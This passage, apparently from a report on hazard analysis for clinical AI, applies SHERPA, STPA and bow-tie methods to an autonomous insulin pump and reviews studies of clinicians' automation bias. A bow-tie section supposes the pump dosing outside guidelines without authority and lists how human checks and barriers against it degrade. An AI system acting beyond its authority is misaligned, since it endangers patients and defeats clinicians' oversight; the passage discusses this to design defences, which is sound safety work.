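If "low" means that nobody has known the error to happen, every error with a new pump counts as low, because nobody has used the pump yet. The SAM team faced this problem, as does any manufacturer before its first trial. For new designs, Annett advises looking at records from comparable equipment and pressing the designer with "what if" questions.

### Why people fail, and who would know

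An error mode describes what went wrong but not why. A nurse who fails to switch the pump to manual may have pressed the neighbouring button (a slip), forgotten (a lapse), believed that the pump was already in manual (a mistake), or known the rule and left the pump on automatic because there was no time to run the infusion by hand (a violation). Training might prevent the mistake but would do little to prevent the slip, and the reason hardly matters if a redesign makes the error impossible. Henderson and Hunter look into the reasons only for errors that could lead to serious harm, because doing so for every step takes too long.

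Performance-influencing factors make any of these failures more or less likely. In *Estimating the impact of label design*, Aceves-Gonzalez, Caro-Rojas and colleagues (2024) asked eight experienced nurses in Bogotá to imagine an afternoon in neonatal intensive care, with eight babies to look after and two drugs due for one of them in ten minutes. The factors the nurses identified included too little time to detect and correct errors, no independent check, and distractions. They also assessed look-alike drug labels, the factor the researchers most wanted to study.

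The nurses also disagreed with the method's standard description of their task, which assumed highly motivated staff with time to correct a mistake. They pointed out that neither the motivation nor the time was guaranteed. A human factors specialist working alone could easily have accepted the description. Aceves-Gonzalez and colleagues explain that critics of single-assessor methods have raised this problem before, because such specialists often lack first-hand experience of highly specialised care.

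A group analysing the insulin pump would need bedside nurses, a doctor, a pharmacist, someone who can change the pump's design and a facilitator who knows the method. Sujan, Embrey and Huang (2020), in *On the application of Human Reliability Analysis in healthcare*, argue that patients should also take part, and call for a rigorous evaluation of whether the methods are worth the resources they require.

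Some factors, such as a small display or two similar syringes, belong to a particular step, and the group can assess them as it works through the task. Others, such as tiredness and staffing, affect every step. Henderson and Hunter find that people struggle to connect these general factors to a particular task, and imagine someone replying, "Well I am tired, but it's nothing to do with this task". They suggest assessing general factors separately, across the whole site. For a hospital, that would mean raising the night rota with whoever can change it instead of writing "fatigue" in 40 rows.

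The cost in time is real. If each of 115 steps had six modes to consider, the group would face 690 questions, which at a minute each is more than 11 hours. People lose heart well before that, and may have little attention left for the steps that matter. Henderson and Hunter start by asking what the worst failure in this part of the task would be, and only then prompt for the modes that nobody has mentioned. They also sketch a simple screening score, though they do not yet use it formally:

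Screening score = hazard × protection

The hazard score is 1 if the step could lead to serious harm and 0 otherwise. The protection score is 1 if an engineered barrier would stop the harm and 2 if only a person would. The group multiplies the two scores. Labelling the syringe scores 1 × 2 = 2, typing in a rate that the pump's hard limit would block scores 1 × 1 = 1, and filing the paperwork scores 0. The group then spends most of its time on the steps that score 2.

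### What pharmacists found when they tried it

In *Predicting dispensing errors in community pharmacies*, Ashour, Phipps and Ashcroft (2022) applied the whole procedure to dispensing. Ashour, a pharmacist, observed work at three English pharmacies for 12 hours and drafted an HTA. Seven community pharmacists with eight to 38 years' experience corrected it in one focus group and went through SHERPA in three more, each lasting about an hour or a little longer.

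The group identified 88 potential errors, including 28 in producing the labels and 28 in the pharmacist's final check. The most common error mode was an omitted check, with 19 entries. The group rated 67 of the 88 errors as unlikely and 51 as low in severity. The total does not show how many errors actually happen, because it counts errors that seven people considered possible.

The most useful finding, from the recovery column, was that the pharmacist could catch most earlier errors, including the serious ones, at the final check, but almost no later step could catch an error made during that check. Although the process had many small safeguards on paper, in practice it depended heavily on one person not being interrupted.

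The group was better at identifying problems than at proposing remedies. Ashour and colleagues sorted its 35 proposals with a hierarchy from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which ranks a remedy higher the less it relies on people changing their behavior. Only five were strong, such as separating work areas or simplifying the patient records. Fourteen were intermediate and 16 were weak, mostly training and new procedures. The pharmacists suggested scanning barcodes but did not mention dispensing robots, possibly because they only considered changes they could make themselves. Similarly, a group made up only of nurses might propose more training on an insulin pump, even if the manufacturer could fix the problem by moving a button.

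Lane, Stanton and Harrison (2006), in *Applying hierarchical task analysis to medication administration errors*, used HTA and SHERPA to study how nurses give drugs on hospital wards. They note that nurses often get the blame simply because they are last in the chain. In a thesis on the same task, Lane found that the predicted errors, including omitted drugs, wrong drugs and wrong doses, matched the types that observers had recorded on wards. This mildly supports the method, since most nurses could have named those types without it.

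### A worked table for the pump

All the entries and ratings in the table below are invented for illustration. Each rating gives likelihood first, then severity, as low (L), medium (M) or high (H). A real table would list several errors for each step.

| Step and class | Error | Consequence | Recovery | Rating | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Confirm the patient (checking) | Right check on wrong object: nurse scans a spare wristband left on the desk | Pump loads another patient's order | Nurse reads the name on the pump before starting it | M, H | Stop printing spare wristbands; show name and age in large type |
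| 1.2 Label the syringe (action) | Right action on wrong object: insulin label goes on a syringe of another drug | Pump delivers the wrong drug at insulin rates | Second nurse, if present while the first prepares the drugs | L, H | Stock enough ready-made, factory-labelled syringes |
| 2 Inform the pump that the feed has stopped (communication) | Information not communicated | Insulin continues at a rate meant for a patient who is being fed; glucose falls | Sensor detects the fall, but the insulin already given keeps working | M, H | Link the feeding pump so that a stop registers automatically |
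| 3.1 Answer an alert (retrieval) | Information not obtained: nurse silences the alert without reading it | Pump stays at its maximum rate while glucose remains very high | Alert repeats after 15 minutes | H, M | Send the repeat to a second person; remove alerts that need no action |
| 3.2 Review a proposed change of scale (checking) | Wrong check on right object: nurse confirms that the new scale is an approved one, not that it suits the patient | Doses rise because of a false high reading | Blood sample from another site, if anyone takes one | M, H | Show the reason for the change; require a separate glucose test first |
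| 4.1 Take back control (selection) | Wrong selection: nurse chooses "pause", which ends after ten minutes, instead of "manual" | Pump resumes and alters the rate that the nurse set | Nurse notices the rate changing | M, H | Keep the pump in manual until a person returns control to it |

A barcode scanner would not catch the error in the second row, because it reads the label and the label is for insulin. A team that listed "pump scans barcode" under recovery would be counting a safeguard that does not work for this error. Wherever the pump appears in that column, it can correct the human error only if it can detect it independently, as it can with the glucose sensor when the feed stops.

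### What to add for the AI component

SHERPA was developed long before pumps proposed treatment, and an analyst who applies it only to the nurse's manual steps will miss a lot. HTA can include the pump because, in Annett's account, either a person or a machine may carry out an operation. The analyst can add the pump's steps and note beside each one who would notice if the pump did it badly, and from what evidence. If nobody would notice, the team has found a problem before considering the error modes.

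Checking a machine's output needs a more detailed breakdown than "nurse confirms". A nurse could press the button without looking, check the wrong thing, or review the change an hour after it took effect, and the log would show the same confirmation each time. It is better to divide step 3.2 into reading the pump's reason, comparing it with an independent glucose reading, considering what has changed in the patient, and accepting or rejecting the proposal. The accept-or-reject step also needs a row for under-reliance, in which the nurse rejects a change the patient needed.

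Errors caused by the pump's silence are harder to find, and preventing the errors in the six rows would not have saved the patient in the opening scene. In HTA, every operation begins with an input, such as an alert. Silence provides no input, so an HTA built around the pump's alerts has no step at which a nurse would discover that an alert should have sounded, and SHERPA can only find errors in steps that the HTA includes.

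The team has to create the step and give it an input that does not depend on the pump, such as a time or an event. A new step 3.3 might read: "At the start of the shift, every four hours and after any new diagnosis, compare the pump's target with the patient's condition." The team can then apply the error modes to this step. The nurse might omit the check on a busy night, or make the wrong check, as in the opening scene, and confirm only that the trace is within the pump's range. There may be no recovery until the next ward round. An automatic prompt from the electronic record would be a stronger remedy than a poster.

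Staff also have to give the pump information that its sensors cannot supply. On the English surgical unit in *Using video reflexive ethnography*, insulin ran through a syringe pump and glucose fluid through a separate pump of another type, so one could stop while the other continued. A nurse who manages both by hand can allow for that, but an autonomous insulin pump can do so only if someone enters the change or the two devices share data. The HTA should therefore include a step for informing the pump of anything that alters the need for insulin but that its sensors cannot detect.

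SHERPA's communication modes mostly work for these steps if the pump is treated as the recipient. A nurse may enter nothing, enter the wrong feed rate, or record that the feed has stopped without recording that it will restart after a scan. The team should add a mode for information that arrives late, because SHERPA has none and, when a patient is on insulin, a correct message that arrives 40 minutes late can do as much harm as no message. The modes also apply to messages from the pump to the nurse. For example, an "uncertainty marker" is an incomplete communication if it does not make clear whether the nurse has to decide anything.

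### Where a finished table can mislead

Two competent groups can produce different tables for the same task. Lane cites a study in which 25 novices used SHERPA to predict errors on a vending machine. They scored 0.74 for validity (how well the predictions matched real errors) and 0.65 for reliability (how consistent the predictions were). In another study, eight novices predicted errors on a car radio-cassette player and scored 0.2 for validity and 0.4 for reliability. Both studies tested novices on consumer devices, so the figures are weak evidence of how an experienced clinical group would perform, but the gap between them is a reason not to treat any one table as definitive.

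A finished table doesn't usually show this disagreement. The pharmacists differed, based on their own experience, over how likely many errors were, but settled on a single letter for each. Severity was just as hard to rate. They would rate a label that lists two paracetamol tablets instead of one as low in severity for most patients, but as high if the patient has liver disease or the label lists three. Ashour and colleagues treat such ratings as averages that change with the case. Practitioners usually seek consensus through discussion, and some add data from incident reports. It also helps to write "M (range L to H)" with a brief reason, so that later readers know which ratings the group disagreed about.

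If the task description leaves something out, the table will not show the omission. Analysts are worse at HTA than its popularity suggests. Annett reports that trained students still did poorly when they analysed painting a door or making a cup of tea. He also cites a survey of defence projects in which only half the studies specified a stop rule. Even with a sound HTA, a group may discard an error as too unlikely to list. Lane gives the example of failing to hang up an infusion bag. Most nurses would call this impossible, but it can happen when the ward runs short of stands or somebody takes the bag down to move the patient.

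Practitioners deal with this by taking the HTA back to the staff who do the work, more than once. They can also record which errors they discarded and why, so that someone can later check whether the reasons still hold. A manufacturer cannot assume that one table will serve every hospital. According to *Variability in Intravenous Insulin Infusion Management in Italian Intensive Care Units*, nurses report different thresholds for starting insulin, methods of measuring glucose and intervals between checks. Because an HTA presents the work as an orderly sequence, the group should also pick a few steps and ask what happens if the nurse has to leave halfway through.

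Some harm does not start with a person making an error at a step. In an observational study that Lane describes, 39% of drug administration errors at a UK hospital arose because the drug was not on the unit. SHERPA would record these as "action omitted" by the nurse. It also has no error modes for a drifting glucose sensor or an algorithm trained on data from the wrong patients. A table with this weakness is easy to recognise because nearly every remedy is aimed at the nurse. Analysts usually deal with this by analysing the equipment separately and entering its failures as conditions that the nurse has to detect.

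Conflicts between goals are harder. Suppose a nurse leaves a glucose alert unread for ten minutes because the patient's blood pressure is collapsing. In the table, this would count as a retrieval error, and the suggested remedy might be training, although the nurse made the right choice. For each serious error in the table, the facilitator can ask the group when a good nurse would act this way on purpose. If the group quickly thinks of an answer, the remedy is probably to change staffing, the alert's design or who else receives it.

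## Finding hazards in the interactions between people and machines

Suppose a patient's glucose drops to the bottom of the safe range. The nurse follows the ward's protocol for low glucose and gives intravenous sugar solution. The reading climbs steeply, so the autonomous pump raises the insulin, as designed. An hour later the sugar has been used up, but the insulin is still working, and the glucose is lower than before. A SHERPA team could check every step and find no error, because the nurse gave the right treatment at the right time and the pump responded correctly to an accurate reading. The harm came from two controllers, the nurse and the pump, acting on the same patient without information about each other's actions.

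The *STPA Primer* distinguishes accidents caused by component failures from those caused by design flaws or unsafe interactions among components, and describes the second kind as increasingly common. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding how both kinds could happen. The analyst asks who or what controls the patient's condition, and when a command, or the lack of one, would be dangerous, rather than how someone could get a step wrong.

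### STPA in four steps

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how each could happen. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies these steps to an AI that examines a medical image and proposes a diagnosis, which a clinician then accepts or rejects. It leaves out faults in the scanner, the data and the algorithm to focus on the clinician and the AI.

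The first step is to identify losses, which are outcomes that the system's stakeholders cannot accept. Hagiwara and colleagues chose four: harm to the patient, delayed or incorrect treatment, inaccurate diagnoses, and clinicians' loss of trust in the system. They then named five hazards and inverted each to form a constraint.

| Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Clinician relies too heavily on the AI (automation bias) | Clinician must not rely too heavily on the AI |
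| Clinician is averse to algorithms | Clinician must avoid this aversion |
| AI's explanations are inconsistent or unclear | AI must explain its outputs consistently and clearly |
| Communication between clinician and AI breaks down | Communication must be seamless and clear |
| Clinician's understanding does not match the AI's output | Clinician's understanding must align with the output |

Including both of the first two hazards was wise, because a team that worries only about automation bias may fill the screen with warnings until clinicians ignore correct advice too. The last constraint is badly worded, since it could be read as requiring clinicians to agree with a wrong diagnosis.

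The first two hazards also don't meet the handbook's definition of a hazard, which is a state of the whole system. Leveson and Thomas give "operator is distracted" as an example of a cause that people mistake for a hazard, and automation bias is also a cause. The distinction matters because a patient can get the wrong treatment even when the clinician was properly sceptical, for example if the corrected diagnosis never reached the ward. A better way to state the hazard would be "a patient is on a treatment plan based on a wrong diagnosis". The pump hazard from the opening scene, a glucose level too high for this patient with nobody acting on it, meets the definition.

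In the second step, the analyst draws a control structure, a diagram in which commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. Every controller, human or machine, has a process model, its current picture of what it controls. In the diagnosis example, the clinician runs the system, asks for clarification, verifies the result and makes the final decision. The AI supplies the diagnosis, and a separate module supplies the explanation.

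Drawing the diagram can expose faults before any further analysis. Leveson and Thomas mention controllers that lack the feedback they need, feedback that goes to someone who can't act on it, and two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same component. The nurse giving sugar while the pump gives insulin is a case of the last fault. An arrow in the diagram means that a command is possible, not that it will be given or obeyed. The arrow from doctor to pump, for example, means only that the doctor can change the glucose target.

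The structure can include the organisation beyond the bedside. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used STPA in 2025 to examine health software, including decision support, at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They found seven systemic weaknesses, including delayed or unused feedback and a lack of ownership of clinical rules. A hospital with an autonomous pump could have the same problem if nobody was responsible for the pump's dosing rules after installation.

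The third step identifies unsafe control actions. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines one as a control action that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. There are four possibilities to consider for every action, shown here for the pump's call to the nurse:

| Possibility | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Not provided | Pump does not call when glucose is within its limits but too high for a septic patient |
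| Provided, and causes a hazard | Pump calls about a harmless change and draws the nurse away from a collapsing patient |
| Wrong time or order | Pump calls an hour after reaching its maximum rate |
| Wrong duration | Call ends when the nurse silences it, although glucose is still rising |

The first row describes the accident in the opening scene. STPA routinely covers missing alerts, so the team does not have to think of adding a step for them. By the handbook's strict definitions, an alert to a nurse is feedback, not a command, but analysts can ask the same questions about it. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) does so for an early-warning system for sepsis in premature babies. It identifies 12 unsafe control actions, including missing, false and late alarms, too many alerts, and a doctor failing to order a blood culture after relying too much on the algorithm.

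Hagiwara and colleagues found 12 hazards. The AI may give a wrong or misleading diagnosis, or an explanation too incomplete to follow. The clinician may not review the result adequately, may accept it without considering alternatives, or may disregard the AI altogether.

The fourth step is to work out why each of these could happen. Hagiwara and colleagues describe 22 loss scenarios, including one in which the explanation is technically correct but does not fit the way the clinician thinks, so the clinician misreads it. For the pump that fails to call, one scenario is that a doctor records sepsis in the electronic record but the diagnosis is not passed to the pump, which means a data link is needed. In another, the pump receives the diagnosis but has no rule for using it, so the software needs to change.

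Many scenarios involve missing feedback. Leveson and Thomas describe flight simulators in which pilots kept breaking the brake pedals. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator software omitted this movement, so the pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. The best remedy was to correct the software, whereas an investigator looking for pilot error would probably have recommended training.

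### From unsafe actions to design rules

Hagiwara and colleagues derived six design rules from their analysis and traced each one to particular unsafe control actions:

1. Make explanations clear and clinically relevant.
2. Show the system's status and how confident it is.
3. Let clinicians ask for further explanation.
4. Encourage clinicians to trust the AI as much as it deserves, with prompts to reflect and verify.
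5. Keep different explanations consistent, and show where they disagree.
6. Limit the mental effort that the display demands.

The tracing is useful because a designer who wants to remove a prompt can see which unsafe action it was meant to prevent. The rules are fairly general, and most experienced designers would have accepted them without an STPA.

The fifth rule led Hagiwara and colleagues to run several explanation methods on 40 images of skin lesions, because disagreement between methods could warn the clinician to look again. Two methods that highlight the important parts of an image overlapped by only 0.13 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, with little variation between images. The researchers counted anything up to 0.4 as low agreement, so most of the images would trigger the warning, and clinicians would soon learn to ignore it. Their example of a suspicious case, an unusual mole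 that the AI confidently labelled as melanoma, scored 0.363, well above the average. Explanations based on visual concepts agreed more, at 0.70 on a different measure, and comparing them might better separate suspicious cases from ordinary ones.

No clinician has yet used the prototype in a study. The prototype includes summaries written by a language model. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may rely on these summaries without checking the underlying evidence, which would recreate the first hazard on their list.

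### Making a constraint testable

The constraint that a clinician "must not rely too heavily on the AI" can't be tested, because it doesn't define "too heavily", and the designer can't work out from it what to build. By contrast, one of the aircraft constraints in the *STPA Handbook* requires the aircraft to decelerate within a set number of seconds of landing, at a set minimum rate. The example leaves the numbers blank, but an engineer can see what to measure.

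To rewrite the clinical constraint, the team can ask what an observer would see if someone broke it. The observer would see a clinician accept a wrong diagnosis that the same clinician could have caught. A testable version might read:

"In simulated sessions with normal caseload and time pressure, clinicians using the system shall reject at least 90% of the AI's wrong diagnoses and accept at least 95% of its correct ones."

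The percentages are invented. A real team would have to justify them from the harm each kind of mistake causes and from how well clinicians do without the AI. The requirement needs both halves to cover aversion to algorithms as well as automation bias, because a clinician who rejected all the AI's advice would pass the first half.

This version specifies an outcome without prescribing a solution, as Leveson and Thomas recommend at this stage. Once the team has chosen a design, it can add a requirement on the software, such as "The system shall not display its diagnosis until the clinician has recorded a provisional one." A tester can easily check that, but a hurried clinician might type anything to get past the screen, so passing the test would not show that the team had met the outcome requirement.

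### A robot that holds patients for an X-ray

Radiographers cannot physically support a patient during a mammogram because of the radiation, so breast screening is difficult for people with little upper-body strength. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analysed MammoBot, a prototype with two robotic arms that hold the patient in position.

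The researchers first modelled the procedure in eight stages with radiographers, radiologists, roboticists and people with experience of limited mobility. They then applied Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), in which a team asks whether each action or decision could be missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. Finally, they used STPA to examine what the radiographer and the patient might do. This identified 35 unsafe control actions, each assigned to one of the two, and seven common errors that could occur at any stage, such as acting too early or trusting the automation too much.

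Many of the hazards arose even when every component was working correctly. The robot might plan a movement based on the patient's posture before the patient had finished settling into it, or the radiographer might approve the posture too soon. Radiographers' errors tended to involve timing, attention and interpretation, while patients' errors came from movement, discomfort, misunderstanding or difficulty in communicating. Training would do little to reduce patients' errors, because patients would encounter the robot only once every three years.

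Stefanakos and colleagues dealt with the hazards by revising all 19 of their original requirements and adding eight. One original requirement was that the robot respond to a radiographer's command in under a second, but a robot that obeys at once may move before the patient is ready. Under the revised requirement, the robot acts only when set-up is complete, the posture is valid and the patient is ready, and the one-second limit applies after that. The X-ray stays locked until the posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed. Another new requirement addresses role confusion by making the system show, at each stage, whether the robot or the radiographer is responsible for moving on to the next.

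These requirements are much closer to being testable than "clinician must not rely too heavily", though some still lack a numerical value, including the "minimum stabilisation period" after a patient moves. The locks could also cause harm, because a patient who cannot keep still may have to hold an awkward position while the system waits. Stefanakos and colleagues rate a late arm movement as an "annoyance", but a patient in pain might consider it more serious. They accept that they need a finer scale for distress and other non-physical harm. They relied on a model of the procedure and expert judgement, so they still have to find out whether the locks work with real patients.

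### A bow-tie for a pump that exceeds its authority

STPA produces long lists, so for the few hazards that matter most, a bow-tie diagram shows all the defences on one page that a ward manager can read. The hazard goes in the middle. Its causes go on the left, each with barriers that should prevent the hazard, and its consequences go on the right, each with barriers that should limit the harm. The team then asks what could degrade each barrier.

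One hazard in the SAM report is that the pump acts outside clinical guidelines without authority. This may happen without anyone knowing that a decision has been made, whereas a nurse who departs from a guideline knows it and can account for it. The entries below are illustrative.

| Side | Cause or consequence | Barrier | What degrades the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Learning software finds that doses above the guideline control glucose faster | Hard dose limit outside the learning software | Staff raise the limit for one patient and leave it raised for the next |
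| Left | Software update changes the dosing rules | Pharmacist and doctor approve each version before use | Supplier installs updates overnight; approvers see only a summary |
| Left | Pump treats a temporary override as permanent | Override expires after a set time | Busy staff renew it by habit |
| Right | Glucose falls too low | Separate cut-off stops the insulin | Cut-off uses the same sensor as the pump, so one false reading defeats both |
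| Right | Unauthorised dosing continues unnoticed | Pump shows that it is outside the guideline and calls the nurse | Frequent harmless calls; the message doesn't say what to do |
| Right | Unauthorised dosing continues unnoticed | Nurse checks the pump and takes back control | Steady glucose trace gives no reason to check; nurse is with another patient |

The last column is often the most useful because it shows what someone has to maintain. For example, the dose limit in the first row is a strong barrier only if a person or a program resets it between patients.

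Teams tend to write "the clinician will check" wherever they have no other barrier. That check is especially weak against this hazard. The pump may be controlling glucose very well while it exceeds its authority, so the nurse would see a good result and have no reason to look further. To discover the problem, the nurse would have to compare the dose with both the guideline and the prescription. Experiments on automation bias give further reason to doubt that the check would work. Even so, the rules for computer-aided diagnosis depend on this kind of check. Hagiwara and colleagues note that a professional must verify the AI's result before telling the patient.

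A bow-tie diagram can also show one nurse's checks as several separate barriers. Suppose "nurse checks" appears in three places and each check fails one time in ten. If the checks were independent, all three would fail together once in 1,000 times. If the same nurse makes all three and is busy with an emergency, they could all fail together almost one time in ten. The team should count them as one barrier and record what the nurse checks, when, what information the nurse uses that does not come from the pump, and what the nurse should do if the check finds an error. If the team cannot provide these details, it should delete the barrier.

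### Which method to choose

The effort shown for the bow-tie and STPA in this table is a rough judgement.

| Method | What it sees | What it misses | Effort | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHERPA | Errors at each step, and whether anyone could catch them | Hazards with no error at any step; steps missing from the task description | Several group sessions per task, plus the task analysis | A well-defined task, such as loading a syringe |
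| FRAM | How everyday adjustments combine, including those that keep care working | Ordinary slips; which risks matter most | Months of meetings or observation for a whole pathway | Early, before designers understand the work that the AI will join |
| Bow-tie | Barriers against one known hazard, and what weakens them | Hazards that nobody has named; feedback loops | About a day per hazard | A few serious hazards that many people need to understand |
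| STPA | Unsafe or missing commands, missing feedback, conflicting controllers | Detailed slips of hand and eye; how likely anything is | Weeks for one device, much longer for an organisation | Designing a system in which people and software share control |

The work involved in STPA grows quickly with the size of the system. An earlier MIT study of American laboratory data drew on interviews with 50 people and identified hundreds of unsafe actions and scenarios. Beginners may also get stuck on the fourth step. Thomas (2025) recognises this in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* and proposes a more formal structure for the step.

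Tables like this one are not based on fair trials of the methods. The SAM team warned that fair comparisons are nearly impossible because analysts learn about the system as they go. When they start a second method, they already know where the problems are, so that method gets credit for insights that came from the first. The mammography study has this difficulty. Stefanakos and colleagues used SHARD first. When they then applied STPA, they deliberately left out the technical faults they had already found, so the difference between the two lists partly reflects how they divided the work. Their conclusion that either method alone would probably have missed hazards is still plausible.

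A manufacturer designing the insulin pump could reasonably use FRAM to understand how the ward works, STPA to design the shared control, SHERPA to analyse the tasks that STPA shows to be critical, and bow-ties to examine the few worst hazards. A hospital buying a finished pump cannot redesign the software, so it would do better to ask for the manufacturer's STPA and spend its time on SHERPA and bow-ties for local procedures.

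### When an AI writes the first draft

A language model can draft a hazard analysis in minutes, and many safety teams now start from such a draft. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that this can make the final analysis worse, even if everything in the draft is correct. The engineer thinks in the draft's categories and spends time checking its entries that could have gone into looking for missing ones. An engineer who thinks of a new hazard may doubt it because the AI did not mention it, and managers who see how quickly the draft was produced may shorten the schedule.

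Siddique turns this argument into a formula. Let A be the share of hazards that the AI finds and H the share that an unaided engineer finds. When one engineer reviews the AI's draft:

Share found = A + (1 − A) × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × H

The four decimals represent the four effects in the order given above. With A at 65% and H at 85%, the pair finds 68% of the hazards, fewer than the engineer would find alone. If the engineer works first and the AI then looks for gaps, the model gives 90%.

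These figures are theoretical, and Siddique states that the values are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The result also depends heavily on how many hazards the AI finds by itself. By this formula, reviewing a draft is no worse than working alone once the AI finds about 84% of hazards (the paper gives 74%, which does not follow from its equation). A third arrangement, in which people and AI work separately and then merge their lists, scores 88%, but that assumes three human analysts. Having three reviewers would raise the 68% to about 73%, so the number of people explains some of the gap.

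Researchers have measured the quality of the drafts. Siddique cites one study in which 64% of a language model's responses contained something useful, and another in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed for an STPA. In a third, only 19% to 37% of the scenarios from four models were valid. These studies used older models, and current ones would probably do better. The closest measurement of an effect on people is from an experiment with 758 consultants, whose performance fell by 19 percentage points when they used AI on a task beyond its abilities. The consultants were not safety engineers and were not looking for hazards.

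Anchoring is well established in other kinds of judgement, so safety engineers are probably prone to it too. The team can avoid it with little effort by writing its own list of hazards first, saving it with a date, and only then asking the AI what is missing. An assessor can ask to see that first list. If there isn't one, the assessor can pick a hazard that the AI was unlikely to know about, such as a local habit of renewing overrides, and check whether the analysis includes it.

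## Over-reliance on AI advice and what reduces it

A nurse who must confirm the pump's proposals protects the patient only by refusing the wrong ones. Researchers can test whether clinicians refuse wrong advice by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. Most experiments involve doctors making diagnoses, and few involve nurses or devices. AI advice usually helps on average, but clinicians also follow a good deal of wrong advice and reject a good deal of right advice.

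*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to, commission and omission. A nurse makes an error of commission by confirming a dose increase that the pump suggested because of a false high reading. The nurse in the opening scene made an error of omission by missing a problem because the pump did not flag it. The opposite failure is under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice.

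Researchers have studied errors of omission less, perhaps because the AI gives no advice to accept or reject. The clearest evidence comes from breast screening. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites work in which wrong prompts from detection software led readers to miss cancers they had identified correctly without it. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews similar evidence that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer.

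Written advice can also leave things out. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 100 cases that general physicians might refer to a specialist. Following a model's recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A doctor who treats an incomplete answer as complete will omit the missing test or treatment.

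### What happens when researchers plant errors

Dratsch and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, and showed them a suggested rating from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped, but the experts still got more than half of the ratings wrong when the AI did. (These figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so they don't show how much worse wrong advice is than none.)

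Qazi and colleagues tested physicians who had been taught about such errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes their randomised trial, which ran in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received recommendations without errors, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

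| Outcome | Advice without errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the six cases came with sound advice in both groups. If the groups did equally well on those, wrong advice lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points on the other three. Also, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

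### Counting the help that clinicians refuse

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, counted both the helpful and the harmful changes physicians made to their answers after seeing an AI's answer. Counting only the harmful ones can make even a helpful AI look dangerous. The study used the AI's own mistakes rather than planted ones. Each of 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw a language model's choice and cited sources, judged whether each source supported that choice, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

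Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 images of eardrums to 259 Swedish primary care physicians and medical students. Participants diagnosed every image alone, and then again with fictitious AI advice that was right for 18 images and wrong for three. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, but on the three images with wrong advice it fell from 41% to 25%.

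Both studies recorded an answer before the advice, so it is possible to look separately at the decisions in which clinician and AI disagreed and one of them was right:

| Study | Clinician wrong, AI right: clinician switched to the right answer | Clinician right, AI wrong: clinician kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 110 of 171 (64%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |
| Hedman and colleagues | 784 of 1,530 (51%) | 148 of 322 (46%) |

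In both studies, clinicians failed to use right advice far more often than they gave in to wrong advice, simply because the AI was usually right. The dermatology physicians left 61 errors uncorrected and gave up 17 right answers to a wrong AI. (The 784 is uncertain, because the study's own counts imply an assisted accuracy of 70%, not 75%. Its counts for wrong advice do match its reported results.)

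The 17 abandoned answers are 2% of all 736 decisions but 35% of those in which the physician was right and the AI wrong. Rosbach and colleagues found that wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of consultations, close to the 6% to 11% in earlier medical research. These rates are low partly because most advice in such studies is right. For the pump, the relevant figure is the chance that the nurse misses an error when there is one, so anyone estimating probabilities needs to know whether a study reports the rate across all decisions or only across those in which the AI was wrong.

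Under-reliance can do harm even among specialists. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a study from October 2026, clinicians initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They were right in 95.9% of the 395 cases where they then accepted its diagnosis, but in only 31.7% of the 104 where they rejected it. Professors of otology rejected the AI's diagnosis in about a third of their disagreements, more often than residents did, and were right in 42.3% of those rejections. Some of the rejected diagnoses were probably also wrong, so accepting the AI's diagnosis would not have corrected every error.

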